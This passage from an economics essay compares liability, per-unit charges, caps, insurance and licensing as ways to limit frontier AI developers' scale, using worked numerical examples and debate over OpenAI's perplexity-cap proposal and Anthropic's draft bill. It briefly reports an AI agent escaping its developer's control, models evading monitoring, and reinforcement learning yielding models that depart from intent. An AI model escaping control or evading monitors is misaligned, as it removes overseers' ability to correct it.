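Texas is also an encouraging example because the companies that took over the activity were cleaner, so harm fell even though most of the output continued. If careless foreign rivals replaced an AI developer's services, harm could rise instead.

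Finally, Boomhower's estimates are averages over thousands of companies. An exit rate of 28% is useful for predicting how many of 1,600 small drillers will leave, but it is almost no help in predicting what half a dozen AI developers will do, since one company's decision to stop could remove a large part of the industry's activity.

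## Limiting scale directly with licences, taxes, insurance or caps

A government that is satisfied with how negligence law controls the care developers take can keep that law and also limit scale directly. It could charge developers for each unit of use, cap the number of units, require developers to insure, or require a licence before release. Unlike lawsuits, these measures apply before anyone is hurt.

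### When regulation does better than lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually understand their own activities better than officials do, which favours liability over direct regulation. Frontier developers know more about their models than any government does, but they understand the chance of a catastrophe much less well. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing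 risks that nobody yet understands. A regulator can order tests that developers would avoid for this reason. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed.

The case for regulation over liability is stronger when developers could not pay for the harm they cause. This applies to catastrophes but not to ordinary accidents, which the largest developers can afford. The case is also stronger when developers are likely to escape suit, which is a greater concern when criminals use a model against strangers than when a chatbot harms its own user.

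Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise everyone, including the careful. A regulator could not license every car journey, for example, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A regulator with 500 staff costing $300,000 each would spend $150 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the industry invests.

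A government can combine regulation with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulation alone falls short because the regulator does not know how risky each company is, and liability alone falls short because some companies would escape suit or be unable to pay. When both are used, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because liability still gives the riskiest companies a reason to exceed it.

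Amodei takes a similar view in the November essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants regulation as well as tort liability, and does not think complying with regulation should protect a company from lawsuits. But he would make companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, so something other than liability would still have to deal with harm that occurs despite reasonable care.

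### A charge on each unit

Suppose the government adds a charge of 20 per unit to negligence in the base example. The developer still takes care, because it would be liable if it did not. Each unit now costs it 10 for care and 20 for the charge, so it expands until

100 − 10z = 30, which gives z = 7.

Welfare is 245, the highest possible. The developer also earns 245, as it would under strict liability, but it pays 140 to the government instead of to victims.

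The developer pays the charge in advance, so the charge works even if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, and no victim has to trace her injury to a particular model. But officials have to estimate the residual harm, and the developer gains nothing by reducing that harm until they revise their estimate. The charge also has to fit the liability rule. If a legislature later adopted strict liability and kept the charge, the developer would pay for the harm twice and deploy five units. Welfare would be 225, no better than under negligence alone.

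The harder problem is choosing a unit to charge for. Officials could measure the computing power used in training fairly easily, because large training runs need large data centres. But a charge on training can affect only which models exist, not how widely people use them, because training happens once, before anyone uses the model. In the base example, a charge of 140 on training would leave deployment at nine units, and a charge above 405 would stop the project.

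It would also become weaker over time. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research came from using computing power more efficiently. If that continued, developers would pay less each year to train a model of the same ability.

Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are closer to actual use. But developers divide text differently, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A charge per token would therefore tax the same page more heavily at Anthropic, and any developer could reduce its bill by switching to longer tokens. A charge per character would solve that problem, but it would still tax a recipe as much as a hacking tool of the same length. In 2025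 Amodei suggested a levy of perhaps 3% of revenue, to share the gains from AI rather than to prevent accidents. A levy on revenue would miss free use of chatbots.

For autonomous systems, officials could charge developers for each hour an agent runs, but a developer could halve the charge by running half as many agents at twice the speed. A developer's internal use of AI is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates computing power, how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. Officials could base a charge on figures like these, but a developer that had to pay for automated research would have a reason to classify it as something else.

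Evasion can do more damage than the charge prevents. Suppose the developer in the base example can halve its measured use by spending 5 per unit on changes that do nothing for safety. This cuts the charge by 10 per unit, so the developer makes the changes and deploys 7.5 units. Welfare falls to about 206, compared with 225 with no charge. If the changes cost nothing, the developer would deploy eight units and welfare would be 240, so the harm comes from the money spent on avoiding the charge. Officials could detect the evasion if the taxed quantity fell while the number of users and the number of injuries did not.

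### When a cap is better than a charge

In the base example, a cap of seven units produces the same welfare as a charge of 20. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains how the two can differ when officials make mistakes. If officials misjudge only the harm, both instruments lead to the same wrong scale. For example, estimating the harm at 40 per unit when it is really 20 leads to five units either way. But if officials misjudge what the activity is worth, a charge, unlike a cap, lets the developer act on its own better knowledge.

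That freedom is dangerous if a few extra units would do great damage. Let k be how quickly the value of a further unit falls as deployment grows, as before, and let m be how quickly the harm from a further unit rises. If officials misjudge the value of every unit by v, society loses

under a cap: v²/(2(k + m))

under a charge: v²m²/(2k²(k + m)).

The cap does better when m is greater than k. In the table, officials think the first unit is worth 80 when it is worth 100, and reasonable care still costs 10 per unit.

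| Harm from a further unit | Best number of units | Under a cap: units, loss | Under a charge: units, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at any scale | 7 | 5, 20 | 7, 0 |
| Rises by 10 with each unit, from zero | 4.5 | 3.5, 10 | 5.5, 10 |
| Rises by 30 with each unit, from zero | 2.25 | 1.75, 5 | 3.75, 45 |

A charge should work better than a cap for fraud or bad advice, because the ten-millionth user probably adds about as much harm as the millionth. A cap is more suitable if danger rises sharply past some point. For example, if a developer ran more agents than its staff and software could monitor, the additional agents might do serious damage before anyone noticed.

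Developers have a financial reason to prefer caps to charges. In the example, a free allowance of seven units would leave the developer with a profit of 385, compared with 245 under the charge and 405 under negligence alone. The plans that leading developers put forward in autumn 2026 to slow AI development relied on limits and tests. This fits their financial interest, but it would also make sense if they believed that the danger rises steeply.

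### OpenAI's proposal to cap capability

The most detailed of these plans concerns how capable models become, rather than how many people use them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

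In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the idea company policy on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To exceed each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI says that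 it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped. It says that shared rules would stop cautious developers from falling behind. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three weaknesses as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he compared several OpenAI models on a combined measure of capability.

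| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal.

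Kaplan also objects that developers could respond by changing their training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. They could also rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track how capable fully trained models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

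Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could game such a limit. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Outside auditors would probably catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. The paper also warns that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if a developer later broke the limit or the industry relaxed it.

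They still support the proposal, provided an independent body judges compliance. In their view, a temporary limit would provide more time, and developers could fix a flawed measure once they had agreed to use one. They also think a third party could easily build a shared set of texts for comparing companies, which would deal with much of the difficulty over tokens. Their defence is persuasive if the alternative is no limit, but weaker if developers would respond by moving quickly to a riskier kind of training, which is Kaplan's main concern.

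Even a perfect capability limit could only keep the residual harm of each unit from rising, and would leave the number of users uncontrolled.

### When insurance premiums follow scale

Compulsory insurance restrains scale only if each further unit raises the premium by about as much as it raises expected harm. Under negligence it would not, because a careful developer owes nothing for residual harm, so its insurer would pay almost nothing beyond legal costs and mistaken verdicts. Adding compulsory insurance to negligence would therefore leave the developer in the base example at about nine units. Insurance can help strict liability control scale but cannot replace it.

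The premium must also depend on actual use. Insurers often base a business's liability premium on its sales, but this would leave out free users. And if the price of access halved while use doubled, neither sales nor the premium would change. It would work better to base each year's premium on the previous year's use. At a discount rate of 10%, a developer that expected to renew its policy would treat next year's premium of 20 per unit as a cost of about 18 today, and would deploy 7.2 units.

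Insurers have so far been reluctant to cover large AI risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. In November 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the insurers that asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, the standard liability wording that Verisk, an insurance data company, writes for American insurers has included optional exclusions for generative AI.

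Specialists have offered cover for smaller risks. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when AI tools such as chatbots perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched the same year to combine insurance for AI agents with safety audits. Such policies may encourage businesses that use AI to choose safer products, but they are far too small to make a frontier developer pay for catastrophic risk, since even $300 million of cover is 0.15% of a $200 billion loss.

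Trout argues that making insurance compulsory would spread the risk more widely, because safer developers could not opt out. Insurers would have to study how a catastrophe might happen, because there are too few past disasters to calculate from. He suggests regulating premiums, or letting developers own the insurer jointly, so that a single pool could not overcharge them. The scheme would be failing if two developers paid similar premiums even though one ran ten times as many agents, or if the policies excluded the disasters that lawmakers had in mind.

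### Who has to prove what

A licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, as a drug company must do for a new drug. If the government instead has a power to block releases, the developer can release the model unless the government shows that it is too dangerous. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 would create a power to block.

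Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found such an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

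*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a court could halt a model for 45 days under the draft bill. The bill sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the bill could reach models that fall below California's threshold.

Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised changes.

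Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the company's draft bill put its existing policy ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things it wanted. He said the company's ideas about slowing development were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a company's draft bill as a statement of what it is asking for.

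The dispute is partly about who must prove the danger, but how likely the danger must be can matter more. Suppose a model is worth 400 to society and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs 10,000. Nobody should release it, because the expected harm is 1,000. But if the test is what is more likely than not, the model would be released whoever has the burden of proof, because the government could not show that disaster was likely and a developer applying for a licence could show that the model was probably safe. Officials should be able to stop this model whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 4%. A court that read "imminent" to mean that harm was likely and close at hand would allow the release. The Senate negotiators faced a similar choice, since, as Stan reported, they had not settled how much power to give the government.

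A licence can also limit scale if officials grant it for a certain number of users and raise the number as evidence accumulates. This works well for common harms but badly for rare disasters. If agents run for a million hours without a serious accident, officials can be 95% confident that the true accident rate is below about three per million hours. But a developer deploying nine units would have to go more than 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of one is below one in 10,000 per unit each year.

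A licensing system would be failing if officials never refused an application even though independent testers kept finding serious faults in approved models. It would also be a bad sign if developers published a model's weights abroad after officials had refused to license the model at home.

### The case against any limit

Every limit prevents some good uses along with the bad ones. As with strict liability, the right charge is the residual harm minus the benefits to outsiders. Officials may also be too cautious because the victims of an accident are easy to identify, whereas patients who would have recovered with the help of a delayed model never find out that it would have helped them.

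Limits can protect established developers too. A licence that cost 100 a year would reduce the base developer's profit from 405 to 305, but would keep out a newcomer that expected to earn 80. Exempting developers below a revenue threshold would spare the newcomer, but would also leave a small company free to do something dangerous. Caps are worse if the government allots allowances by past use, because the largest developers then get a valuable right for free. Auctioning the allowances avoids this. Less competition could also make the charge too high. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a company with market power already sells too little, so a charge for the full harm can reduce its output below the best level.

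American politicians' most common objection is foreign competition. How much it matters depends on what the government limits. A charge on use within the United States can apply to foreign and American services alike, as a sales tax does, but a limit on training applies only to companies within the government's reach. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chip technology. His argument supports a short delay better than a permanent limit, because the lead could run out.

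Each of these objections is stronger against some instruments than others. The objection about lost benefits is strongest against strict caps on ordinary use, and the one about foreign competition is strongest against limits on training. Rejecting a small charge on domestic use on these grounds would require showing that the outside benefits are about as large as the residual harm.

### Choosing for a chatbot

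Suppose a consumer chatbot has the costs and harms of the base example. Each unit causes a residual harm of 20 through many small injuries, such as emotional distress and harm from bad medical advice. The developer can pay for these injuries, and they happen often enough for officials to estimate their frequency. But many victims won't sue over a small loss, and courts would struggle to decide what part the chatbot played in each case.

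Negligence should continue to control care here, and a low charge can limit scale. A charge of 10 would reduce deployment from nine units to eight and raise welfare from 225 to 240, which is three-quarters of the possible gain. Starting low is also safer, because a charge of 10 improves on negligence alone whenever residual harm minus outside benefits is more than 5 per unit, while a charge of 20 does so only when that figure is more than 10.

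A cap would be a poor choice, because officials know little about what the chatbot is worth to its users and the harm does not rise sharply with scale. A licence for each release would add cost and delay without limiting use. The charge gains only 15, so if collecting it and preventing evasion cost more than that, the government should rely on negligence law alone for the chatbot.

### Choosing for an agent model

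Now suppose an agent model causes the same average harm, 20 per unit with reasonable care and 40 without. All of it comes from the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. With reasonable care, that chance is one in 10,000 per unit each year. As in Ramakrishnan's example, the developer has assets of $5 billion.

Neither liability rule now secures even reasonable care. The developer can pay only 2.5% of the harm, so a careless unit would cost it 1 in expected damages, while care costs 10. Under either rule it takes no care and deploys 9.9 units, and welfare is about 104. A licence that makes the precautions a condition of running the model would raise welfare to 225, even if the developer then deployed nine units. Officials would have to inspect the safeguards directly, since they could learn very little from years without a disaster.

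Whether to add a charge or a cap depends on how risk grows as deployment expands. If every unit carries the same risk, a charge of 20 per unit brings deployment to seven units and welfare to 245. But suppose the developer can properly monitor only five units, and each unit beyond that causes an expected harm of 200. Five units is then best, and welfare is 225. If officials think the first unit is worth 80 when it is really worth 100, they will expect a charge of 20 to hold the developer at five. The developer will instead deploy seven, and welfare will be −115, whereas a cap of five would have kept it at 225.

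Setting the cap correctly depends on knowing where monitoring fails, so officials should set it a little low. Stopping at four units would cost society 25, while stopping at six would cost 165. Officials could raise the cap once the developer showed, in tests designed by outsiders, that it could catch dangerous behaviour among more agents. Compulsory insurance could pay for the smaller accidents that insurers were willing to cover, and victims should keep the right to sue.

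This combination would be too strict if the developer kept passing those tests and officials still refused to raise the cap. It would be too loose if investigators kept finding harmful agent actions that the developer's monitors had missed, or if customers were running large numbers of agents on downloaded models that the licence did not cover.
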